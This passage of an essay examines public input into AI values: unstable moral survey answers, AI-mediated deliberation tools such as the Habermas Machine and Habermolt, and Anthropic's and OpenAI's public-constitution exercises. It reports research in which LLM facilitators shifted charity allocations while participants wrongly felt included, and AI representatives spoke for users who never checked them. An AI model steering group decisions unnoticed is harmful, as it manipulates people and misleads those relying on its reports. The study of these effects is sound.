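Some of this change may be improvement. The more stable participants relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them, or that they were tired and taking shortcuts. A designer should use their later answers in the first case and their earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from records of choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

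### Twenty people explain their choices

Another team with several of the same members, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), did ask, in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* They interviewed 20 members of the American public in 2024. Each imagined serving on a hospital committee writing rules for allocating kidneys, said which characteristics should matter, and talked through three pairs of patients. Two of the pairs were the same for everyone, and the researchers chose them because people in the 2024 study had often changed their answers to them. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

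Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion while explaining it. One first said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then started to use it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some of them said that more information about the patients might change their decision.

Many interviewees' reasoning did not match the standard models. Ten applied thresholds or otherwise transformed a characteristic before using it. One counted dependants only as present or absent, reasoning that a parent's death is terrible whether it leaves one child or two. The models that Noothigattu and colleagues fitted to Moral Machine visitors, and that Lee and colleagues fitted to the food charity's participants, add a fixed amount for each additional unit of a characteristic. Such a model of this interviewee would treat a second child as an extra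 reason to save the parent, which the interviewee rejected.

Almost all the interviewees said without prompting that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should play no part in allocating kidneys. Moral Machine visitors favoured women when the website made them choose between a woman and a man. Allocating kidneys differs from deciding whom a car should hit, and 20 interviews cannot establish what the public thinks. But Jaques would predict this difference, since the interviewees were thinking about rules and could say that a characteristic was irrelevant.

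### What changing answers mean for each weight

These findings count most against the idea that intuitions should bind. A binding rule requires one answer from each person, and on hard cases many people give different answers on different days. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that studies that do not test for changes over time should not be the basis for policy on such grave matters. People also may not want their intuitions to bind a machine. Of the 20 interviewees, 17 wanted cautious use of AI in allocating kidneys, and many wanted a human to make the final decision.

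A defender of binding surveys could answer that individual changes cancel out in a large sample, and random changes mostly do. Suppose 54 per cent of people usually favour one patient and 46 per cent the other, and everyone has a 14 per cent chance of giving the opposite of their usual answer. The survey will show about 53 per cent against 47, so the majority shrinks but survives. But if thinking more about the question moves people in the same direction, the majority could reverse, and a single survey cannot rule this out.

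One problem with the tiebreaker view is that experts are most likely to disagree about hard cases, where the public is also divided and individuals waver. In one of the repeated pairs, 52.9 per cent of all choices favoured one patient, while individuals contradicted their own usual choice about 14 per cent of the time. A regulator who used that result to break a tie would do little better than tossing a coin. Public opinion can break a tie only when it is firmer than expert opinion, as it seems to be on whether a car should save more lives.

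If public moral intuitions are one reason among others, a regulator can weigh them according to the evidence. A judgment that people repeat, explain and apply to general policies deserves more weight than one that appears only when a website forces a choice. This approach fits the findings best, but it also lets officials dismiss any inconvenient result as unstable. They can reduce that risk by publishing their tests of stability before they see which policy the public prefers.

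Unstable answers matter less when a survey is used to forecast how the public as a whole will react. The survey still has to ask the right question, because someone's choice between two imaginary pedestrians is weak evidence of how they will react to a law, or to a news report about a real child killed by a car. A government that wants a forecast should describe the actual rule to a representative sample, and ask again after people have lived with it.

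The findings give Harris some support, because they suggest that a quick answer to a hard dilemma may not be a settled view. But they do not show that intuitions are irrelevant. People were almost perfectly consistent on the obvious pairs, and they took longer on the divisive ones, which suggests that they were thinking.

For the invented fleet, a regulator could reasonably give heavy weight to the public's support for saving more lives and none to its preference for sparing women. Giving weight to its preferences about age would require better evidence than the Moral Machine provides. To get that evidence, the regulator could describe a general rule, show people how many younger and older pedestrians would die under it each year, offer equal treatment as an option, ask for reasons, and repeat the survey some weeks later. Until then, a ban on using age, like Germany's, is the more cautious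 choice, because it does not single out older people based on a preference that many respondents abandon when they can choose equal treatment.

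## Whether AI-mediated deliberation can scale to a whole society

A citizens' jury could give the regulator of the invented fleet considered judgments about crash risk, but only from the few dozen people who sat on it. The political scientist James Fishkin, who introduced deliberative polling, calls the underlying problem a trilemma. Democracies value political equality (everyone's view counts the same), mass participation, and deliberation (people weigh the arguments before they decide). Fishkin (2020), in *Cristina Lafont’s Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, argues that familiar institutions can achieve any two of these, but usually at the expense of the third.

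| Institution | What it achieves | What it loses | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel chosen by lot | Equality and deliberation | Participation | Almost everyone is left out |
| Open public meetings | Deliberation and participation | Equality | People who give up their time are unlike those who don't |
| National vote | Participation and equality | Deliberation | One vote in millions gives nobody much reason to study the question |

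The loss of participation matters because deliberation changes minds, as it did in Snohomish County. In a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan, held while the government was considering a privatised pension system, participants' support for the idea fell from 69 per cent before deliberation to 29 per cent afterwards. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that giving such a panel power requires "blind deference" from everyone else. A citizen who still supports privatisation cannot know whether deliberating would have changed their mind. Fishkin replies that the deference need not be blind, because others can examine the panel's reason, which was that its members did not want to bear the investment risk themselves.

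Fishkin's fuller answer is to have everybody deliberate. In 2004 he and Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the government would pay citizens to meet in local gatherings of 500, divided into groups of about a dozen. If 100 million people took part, they would form over eight million small groups. Fishkin does not expect to find that many human moderators, so he and colleagues at Stanford have been developing an automated one. It leaves the discussion to the participants, whereas other systems also use software to work out what the participants collectively think.

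### Polis

Polis is an open-source platform, first developed in 2012, that became known through its use in Taiwan. An organiser poses a topic and supplies some short statements, such as "Driverless cars should slow down near schools". Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements for others to vote on, but cannot reply to one another.

The software then groups people who voted alike and looks for statements that appeal across the groups. Revel and Pénigaud point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) that this relies on a particular idea of representation, in which a statement represents the public if people who otherwise disagree endorse it. Suppose two groups are the same size. One statement has the support of 95 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second, and another has the support of 57 per cent of each.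 The first statement is more popular overall, by 60 per cent to 57, but the second appeals more across the groups because a majority of each supports it.

Polis can handle large numbers of people. Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 conversations in *It Takes Three to Converse*, the largest of which had 33,547 participants and over two million votes. Aufstehen, a German political movement, ran that conversation in 2018 to find out what its early supporters wanted.

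However, Gelauff found that the results depend heavily on decisions by the developer and the organiser. The software always reports between two and five opinion groups, so it could not show that a public had seven. The groups also depend on how the software updated them during the conversation, so an outsider cannot reproduce them from the votes alone. The organiser writes the opening statements and decides which new ones to accept. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting has closed.

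Polis therefore gains participation at some cost to deliberation. People react to one another's conclusions, but they have little room to give reasons.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Google DeepMind researchers and their colleagues built a system that starts from people's reasons. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. It is an AI mediator, a system that reads participants' opinions and drafts statements the group might jointly endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure:

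1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings as ballots. It repeats the drafting, prediction and election to produce several winners.
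5. The participants rank these winners themselves, and the group's favourite goes back to everyone.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of it. The system drafts revised statements in the same way, and the participants rank those.
7. Finally, they choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

A round takes about 15 minutes. The participants never talk to one another, just as the two sides in some labour or divorce disputes deal only with a mediator.

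The elections use the Schulze method, a form of pairwise majority voting that finds a winner even when the majorities form a cycle. It also prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting its vote.

The simulated election depends on how accurately the model predicts each person's ballot. Suppose three people discuss whether driverless cars should give pedestrians more room, even if journeys take longer. The candidate statements are "more room everywhere", "more room near schools" and "no change". One of them, Hugo, writes at length about his commute and mentions his daughter's walk to school only in the last sentence, so the model misjudges his first choice.

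| Person | Actual ranking | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Grace | Everywhere, schools, no change | Everywhere, schools, no change |
| Hugo | Schools, no change, everywhere | No change, schools, everywhere |
| Iris | No change, schools, everywhere | No change, schools, everywhere |

"More room near schools" beats each of the other statements by two votes to one in the actual rankings. One mistake in predicting one person's ranking changes the winner to "no change", which beats each of the others by the same margin in the predicted rankings.

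The group may still recover. If "more room near schools" wins one of the repeated elections, the participants can choose it when they rank the statements themselves. If it doesn't, Hugo can ask for an exception near schools in his critique. Both remedies depend on Hugo reading and responding to the draft.

In a larger group, one wrong prediction matters less, but a consistent error can still decide the result. Suppose 520 of 1,000 people prefer "more room near schools" to "no change" and 480 prefer the reverse. If the model gets the preferences of one in ten of the 520 wrong and makes no other errors, "no change" wins by 532 to 468. In their 2026 article on the system's prospects, Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or another language. They suggest letting participants see and correct their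 predicted rankings.

### What the 2024 study found

The 2024 study involved 5,734 people in the UK, most of whom deliberated in groups of about five. In one experiment, the researchers formed 75 groups of six, picked one member of each at random to act as mediator, and offered them a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. The other members compared each mediator's statement with one from the AI and preferred the AI's 56 per cent of the time.

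The human mediators were ordinary participants, so this result does not show that the AI would outperform a professional mediator. The AI's statements were also longer, at about 126 words compared with 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings of how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions did not differ significantly.

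Critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised version to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have liked it merely because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the AI ignored some of them. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side of an issue, so a group of five split four to one scores 60 points. Average agreement rose by about eight points. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not change in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. But groups that preferred the human mediator's statement converged similarly,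 so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

The results for minorities were mixed. In groups that disagreed, the minority averaged 29 per cent of the members. The researchers estimated from the text that the minority's opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the original statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. The statements therefore reflected both sides' views. But people's own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, and the outside raters found the AI no better than the human mediators at including the minority's view.

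The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinion on Brexit did not change. Unlike members of an ordinary citizens' assembly, the participants heard no expert evidence. They also worked in groups of about five, so the procedure produced many separate agreements and was not required to produce one that thousands could endorse.

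### When people could talk to each other

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested AI in live conversations. They put 879 people into groups of three to help divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each of three rounds, the members individually divided a budget among three charities, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, and then divided it again.

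The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three language models acting as facilitators. The second, with 675, compared two styles of facilitation against having no facilitator. The facilitator either summarised the discussion or watched for common failures, such as agreement without reasons, and asked questions.

Facilitation had no statistically significant effect on how much the groups agreed, but it did affect where the money went. Compared with groups without AI, groups with the questioning facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women a share 5.5 percentage points lower, and groups with the summarising facilitator gave it a share 3.8 points lower. For a charity that would otherwise have received a third of the budget, a loss of 5.5 points is about a sixth of its money. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more important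 by repeatedly restating the splits that participants proposed. They had not designed the experiment to test for such shifts, so another study should confirm the size of the effect.

Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure that everyone was heard. The transcripts do not support this. The inequality in how often members spoke was about the same with and without AI. In the second experiment, groups with a facilitator sent an average of 14 messages of their own per discussion, and groups without one sent 15. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". Their measure only counts messages, so it would not show whether a facilitator helped a quiet member's only message get a proper answer. Still, an organiser could not treat participants' satisfaction as evidence that they took an equal part in the discussion.

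These findings may seem to contradict the 2024 study, but the experiments differed in several ways:

| | Habermas Machine | Charity experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Endorse a text on a political issue | Divide a budget among charities |
| Contact between members | None | Live chat for five minutes |
| Role of the AI | Drafts and revises the group's statement | Joins the conversation |
| Preparation of the AI | Trained on earlier groups' ratings and rankings | General-purpose models with written instructions |
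| Comparison group for agreement | People who read one another's opinions | People who talked without AI |

The comparison groups probably matter most. The 2024 study showed that mediation reduced division more than silently reading other people's opinions did, but it did not compare mediation with conversation. In the charity experiments, people who talked could agree well without help. The typical score after the first round's discussion was already about 91 out of 100, which left the AI little to improve. The groups also had a reason to agree, because closer agreement gave their choices more weight in the final donation. People arguing about immigration have no such reward and may disagree more deeply, so an AI mediator could still help them.

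Tessler and colleagues looked for steering too, and found no sign that groups moved in the direction the AI's statements leaned. The charity experiments could detect another kind of bias because some groups made the same decisions without any AI.

### From five people to a million

The case for using AI mediators across a whole society combines three claims: that AI can process everyone's opinions, that the result represents those opinions faithfully, and that it settles the underlying conflict of values. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than for the other two.

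Language models can read far more than any human mediator. Tessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that one model could take in a thousand opinions at once, and they later reported that the longest text a leading model could handle grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) add that each extra participant requires more computing time rather than more staff, and that the price of a given quality of computing has been falling roughly tenfold a year.

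For still larger groups, Tessler and colleagues propose working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten resulting statements into one. A million people would need only six layers. Residents could inspect the statements at every layer, which would be easier than checking one text against a thousand opinions.

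But layers can distort the result. Suppose, as a worst case, that every statement simply follows the majority below it. Six people can control a table of ten, six tables can control a cluster of ten, and six of the ten clusters can control the final statement. With the right seating plan, 216 people (6 × 6 × 6) could outweigh the other 784. Random seating would make this extremely unlikely, and a mediator that included minority views would reduce the distortion. But random seating would also leave a minority of 20 per cent with about two members at a typical table and control of very few tables, so its views would survive only if nearly every table's statement recorded them.

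Representing people's opinions faithfully is harder than processing them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test in which 18 language models summarised 3,000 opinions, 300 on each of ten questions. The models tended to leave out minority positions, and the order in which they received the opinions affected the summaries. The researchers scored the summaries with another model, trained on thousands of people's ratings. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. Because that correlation is still far from perfect, the test is better evidence that the problem exists than of its exact size.

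The Habermas Machine gave minorities more than their proportional weight. But it used simulated elections and a round of critiques, while these models only wrote summaries. Those steps might also protect minorities in a group of thousands, but nobody can infer that from groups of five, where each critic is a fifth of the group and the AI can respond to all of them in a paragraph. In a group of 1,000, a paragraph that satisfied everyone might have to leave out whatever they disagreed about. Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking the widest endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements.

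### Sending an AI representative instead

Even if AI could read a million opinions, a million people would still have to write them, read the drafts and reply. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website, Habermolt, that tries to remove this limit by giving each user an AI representative that takes part when the user is absent.

The representative interviews its user and keeps a written record of their views. It looks through the open deliberations at intervals the user chooses, and joins those for which it judges that it has enough information about the user. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the statements that other representatives have proposed, and may propose one of its own. The site picks the winner using the Schulze method and recalculates the result whenever somebody adds or changes something. Users can edit anything their representative has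 written. A weekly email shows them one of the representative's recent actions, chosen by a model that checks for likely misrepresentation.

By the time of the report, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 representatives. Low and colleagues used this record to examine three things.

The first question was whether the representatives expressed their users' individual views. Opinions that representatives wrote on their own resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649 (identical texts score 1). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer records of a user's views did not make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison is limited because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may already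 have more unusual views. But the repeated phrase is hard to explain unless the language model was supplying much of the content.

Low and colleagues then compared ten ways of producing a group statement. They had two AI judges score how well each statement represented the participants and whether a policymaker could act on it. Habermolt's own method scored highest on representation, but the judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being actionable. They gave a single model told to be specific 3.9 and 2.9. The researchers conclude that the two goals conflict, because a statement that names who must do what by when will lose some supporters. The conflict is plausible, but its size is uncertain because the judges disagreed and the researchers did not ask users for their own ratings. One judge found the specific statement more representative than a plain summary in 26 per cent of comparisons,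 and the other did in 87 per cent.

Finally, the researchers checked whether people corrected their representatives. Of 91 users whose site-hosted representatives had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied, but the site's data don't distinguish them from users who never looked. Correcting the stored record also doesn't change opinions the representative has already submitted elsewhere. The more opinions a representative submits, the more its user has to check, even though representatives are meant to save users time.

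If Hugo had a Habermolt representative, it could make the same mistake about schools as the Habermas Machine did, and Hugo might never know the deliberation had taken place.

### What standing a machine-drafted consensus has

Supporters of AI mediation mostly agree that its results should not be binding. Tessler and colleagues describe the AI's statements as proposals that people can revise or reject. Enríquez and colleagues want AI kept separate from formal decisions. They would use it to help citizens find information, put their views into words and understand others. They think people must do the deliberating themselves to gain its benefits, such as empathy and reconsidered opinions. By that standard, Habermolt's representatives do too much of the deliberating for people.

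A more basic reason for caution, Revel and Pénigaud argue, is that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. The invented electorate of 100 citizens had three different winners under different voting rules, and an AI mediator adds more choices, such as which statements to draft and how to predict rankings. Its output is one of several reasonable pictures of the public. Revel and Pénigaud compare such pictures to a compass, which helps people find their way without fixing their route.

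Election results also depend on the rules and are still binding, but citizens know those rules beforehand, can change them by law, and can recount the ballots. They cannot check in the same way why a model predicted that Hugo would prefer "no change". A government could narrow this gap by using the AI only to draft options and letting people cast the deciding votes, as the Habermas Machine's participants do when they rank statements, though the options would still come from the AI.

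Other critics doubt that the procedure is deliberation at all. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who write alone to a machine miss the disagreements and emotional reactions that would help them understand each other's values. The 2024 study measured whether people endorsed the statements but not whether they came to trust or respect one another. Sætra also worries that people will question a statement less if they think a machine must be neutral. The charity experiments make this worry more concrete, since participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators shifted the money.

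Tessler and colleagues accept that face-to-face meetings may build trust and empathy that their system does not, but they argue that writing privately frees people from social pressure and that excluding most of the population from deliberation also has drawbacks. How much meeting in person matters depends on the purpose. Neighbours who must live together after a dispute may need to meet, but a ministry may be able to learn which objections a draft rule will face without bringing people together.

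Consensus as a goal is also contentious. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs (2026)* summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record points of both agreement and disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their views.

This reply is a good defence of AI mediation, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that the result settles a conflict of values. Suppose a million road users deliberate about the invented fleet, and 95 per cent endorse the statement that cars should protect their passengers without exposing pedestrians to unreasonable danger. Supporters of both software settings can agree with that and still disagree about whether the protective setting's additional pedestrian deaths are unreasonable. If the AI adds a limit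 that rules out that setting, some of the 95 per cent will withdraw their support.

People may also stop being sincere once a statement has consequences. Tessler and colleagues note that their system relies on participants giving honest opinions, and that participants could learn to manipulate it with repeated use. In the fleet's case, a carmaker could encourage its customers to write that they would never accept any added risk to passengers, to try to shift the compromise toward that position.

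A regulator could still make good use of the system by showing the public increasingly precise drafts and noting where support drops. The legislature would then know which questions the public agrees on and which ones legislators have to decide by a vote.

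## Whether AI companies are bound by the public input they collect

A company that consults the public about its own chatbot decides for itself what to do with the answers, whereas a legislature can turn the results of a public consultation into law. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 people what values a general-purpose AI model should follow, but neither company was bound by the results. These exercises are among the closest real counterparts to Rahwan's proposal.

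### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a list of principles, known as a constitution. A model produces two responses to a prompt, and a second model picks the one that better fits a given principle. The chatbot learns from many such choices which responses to prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make these comparisons, and their reasons usually stay hidden. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can more easily understand and debate a written list.

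In 2023 Anthropic's staff chose Claude's principles. In its *Collective Constitutional AI* memo for policymakers, Anthropic acknowledged that a few developers set the values of AI models and that the public had little say. It partnered with the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public control of technology, on an experiment to let members of the public draft a constitution.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey firm recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, though its tools did not allow matching on race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in a pilot without this filter had submitted off-topic statements. The filter made the answers more usable, but it excluded people who don't follow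 news about chatbots and may still be affected by them.

Participants used the Polis platform to vote on short statements, and could add their own after voting on 30. The organisers supplied 21 opening statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that no constitution could fulfil, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

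Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it, so a statement needed support in both to score well. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at about 0.723. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other would have scored 0.72 and just missed. The length of the company's document therefore determined how many of the public's ideas were kept. The researchers matched that length because they knew the training method worked with it.

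Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The scoring gives some protection to a minority that votes as a group, but less to one scattered across both groups. A statement that 14 per cent of each group did not support would still pass, with a score of 0.74.

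The procedure also left out the sharpest conflicts of values. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's 2023 announcement of the results, lists two statements that failed to win support across the groups: that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Leaving out both avoids imposing either view, but the model will still face requests where the two values conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such tradeoffs to the model, whereas Rahwan wanted society to negotiate them.

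### What the public's constitution changed

The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one from Anthropic and one from the public. About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
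|---|---|---|
| Test of general knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as judged by raters | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as judged by raters | 0 | 22 |
| Reliance on social stereotypes | Lower in all nine categories tested | Higher |

The difference of 22 Elo points in harmlessness was only just statistically significant. It means that raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53 of 100 comparisons. Public input therefore reduced performance only slightly, and the model that used it showed less bias.

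The models also behaved differently in conversation. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. This difference fits the public's emphasis on objectivity, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. They also trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic later called a probable mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely models trained this way follow particular principles. A company could therefore adopt the public's principles without knowing how much they had changed its model.

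Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution for Claude. In its announcement, the company said that Claude still relied on the version Anthropic employees had curated. It described the experiment as preliminary and did not separately explain why it kept the staff version. In 2024, with the Claude 3 models, it added a principle on respect for disability rights and credited it to this research.

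The organisers told participants that the process would produce rules for training an AI chatbot, and that the researchers wanted their AI to behave in line with the public's values. Anthropic did train a chatbot on the rules, so what participants had been told was literally true. But a participant could reasonably have expected the rules to govern the chatbot that Anthropic's customers use.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

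In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. It said at the outset that the results would not bind the company, at least for now. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people later informed some changes to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

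OpenAI reported a fuller exercise that August in *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. OpenAI selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 of them, ranking four possible responses to each and explaining their choices, but did not read the Spec itself.

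OpenAI compared these rankings with the Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. That figure may overstate support for the Spec, because the model had already been trained on human preference data and could have predicted what people like even where the Spec was vague. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

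Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, which then went through internal review. OpenAI adopted some and deferred or rejected others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one adopted change, which reworded the Spec's guidance on political content for a broad audience. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes two preferences that OpenAI did not adopt. Participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI declined to allow because of the risk of large-scale manipulation. They also favoured allowing erotica for adults, which OpenAI deferred.

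OpenAI did not show participants the final wording to check that it matched what they meant, whereas people in the Habermas Machine experiments could criticise and vote on the statements written for them. OpenAI lists this omission among the study's limitations, and adds that a largely automated process may not provide enough legitimacy because people find its steps hard to interpret.

The company also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in the Spec's hierarchy. OpenAI's own rules are at the top, and they bind both the businesses that build on its models and the people who use them. Below those are defaults that a business or a user can often change. The public's input thus had the least influence on the rules that individuals cannot change. OpenAI can reply that these include its most important safety rules, where a mistake would do the most harm.

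### Public input in the 2026 documents

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to its announcement, the company sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. The announcement describes no public survey or vote, so the 2023 experiment did not become a regular part of how Anthropic writes Claude's values.

Microsoft took a different approach in September, when it released a draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide development from 2027 and keep humans in meaningful control. *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026) presents the release as a public consultation. People could respond before the code took effect, but Microsoft had already chosen its structure and priorities.

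OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October around five values, including care and human agency, for reasons given in its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company says it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. This arrangement gives people a role as customers but not collectively as the public. Yet OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves.

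Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world now publish model specs but have little independent guidance for writing them.

### Who controlled each step

| Exercise | Who chose the questions? | Who chose the participants? | Who could refuse the result? | Did the company publish reasons for refusing? |
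|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | The organisers set the topic and opening statements; participants added most of the rest | The organisers, through a survey firm | Anthropic | Yes for statements left out; no separate reason for keeping the staff constitution |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes, at least on tailored political content |
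| Claude's constitution, January 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, which chose the experts | Anthropic | There was no public result to refuse |
| Microsoft's draft code, September 2026 | Microsoft, by writing the draft | Respondents, by answering the consultation | Microsoft | Depends on what it publishes with the revised code |

Anthropic's participants had the most freedom because they could raise subjects the company had not thought of. OpenAI's participants could explain their rankings, but only on prompts OpenAI had picked. But OpenAI made more use of the input it collected. Within months, it amended the document that guides its commercial models, while Anthropic applied the public's full list only to a research model.

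Both companies published enough for outsiders to criticise them. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the public's principles, and the researchers released the votes and their code, so anyone can check which popular statements Anthropic's cutoff excluded. OpenAI released its participants' responses, but outsiders cannot check how its reviewers weighed one consideration against another.

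### The case for leaving the decision to the company

OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content best shows why a company might keep the final say. A participant may find one message written for one voter harmless, but a campaign could use the same permission to send ten million voters a different message each, playing on each voter's fears. Participants judged single responses and had no reason to think about the total effect. Jaques made the same criticism of the Moral Machine, which asked about single crashes. OpenAI says its reviewers had to consider such risks and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended.

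The samples are another reason for caution. One thousand Americans who follow news about AI cannot represent everyone who uses Claude, and OpenAI's participants all read English. Huang and colleagues do not claim that their participants expressed the will of the American public. If a company treated such a vote as binding, a small, unelected group would decide for people in other countries, some of whom would have good reason to object.

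The company is also accountable for what its product does. If the public voted for a permissive rule and someone was harmed, the victim would sue the company, and the voters would face no consequences. A binding vote would therefore give the decision to people without the accountability that Rahwan wanted human overseers to have.

These arguments justify letting companies reject particular results, but not giving them unlimited discretion. A company that fears mass manipulation can refuse tailored propaganda and still be obliged to accept the public's choice on matters that do not carry that risk. The companies are also partly responsible for the weakness of the samples, since they decided how many people to ask and whom to exclude. And a company's incentives do not always match the public's. A rule that makes a chatbot less engaging may benefit users but reduce revenue, and if an internal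 review rejects it, the public cannot tell whether the reason was safety or profit.

### Consultation and contract

A contract obliges both sides, but the participants in these exercises gave their time and opinions while the companies promised nothing about how much of the result they would use. Maas and Moreno Inglés's demand that participation have "teeth" applies here, as does Sloane and colleagues' warning about consultations that make a system look legitimate. Huang and colleagues, who ran one of these exercises, write that they did not take lightly the possibility of invoking democratic legitimacy to justify a model's principles. They also worry that their method could distract from public influence over how AI companies are governed.

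Hobbes's sovereign is not a party to the social contract, so a defender could argue that such a contract need not bind AI companies either. But Hobbes's subjects authorise the sovereign to rule them. Nobody authorised Anthropic or OpenAI to decide how chatbots should treat the public, and people who answer a survey are not giving them that authority.

Users accept a company's terms of service, and those who dislike one chatbot's values can try another. This is real consent of the kind Hume respected, at least for people with good alternatives, but it does not cover people who never signed up. Switching chatbots does not protect a voter who receives manipulative messages written with one, or a job applicant whose prospective employer uses one to screen candidates. An algorithmic social contract is supposed to protect such third parties, but neither terms of service nor a survey gives them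 a right against the company.

A company could bind itself to public input without giving up control over safety. Suppose its safety team would accept either a short answer that recommends seeing a doctor or a detailed answer with sources as the default for medical questions. Before consulting anyone, the company could publish both options and promise to adopt whichever one a representative panel preferred after hearing the evidence. The panel's decision would be real but limited, since the company would have written the options. For rules the company was unwilling to let a panel decide, it could promise to answer each recommendation with reasons by a fixed date.

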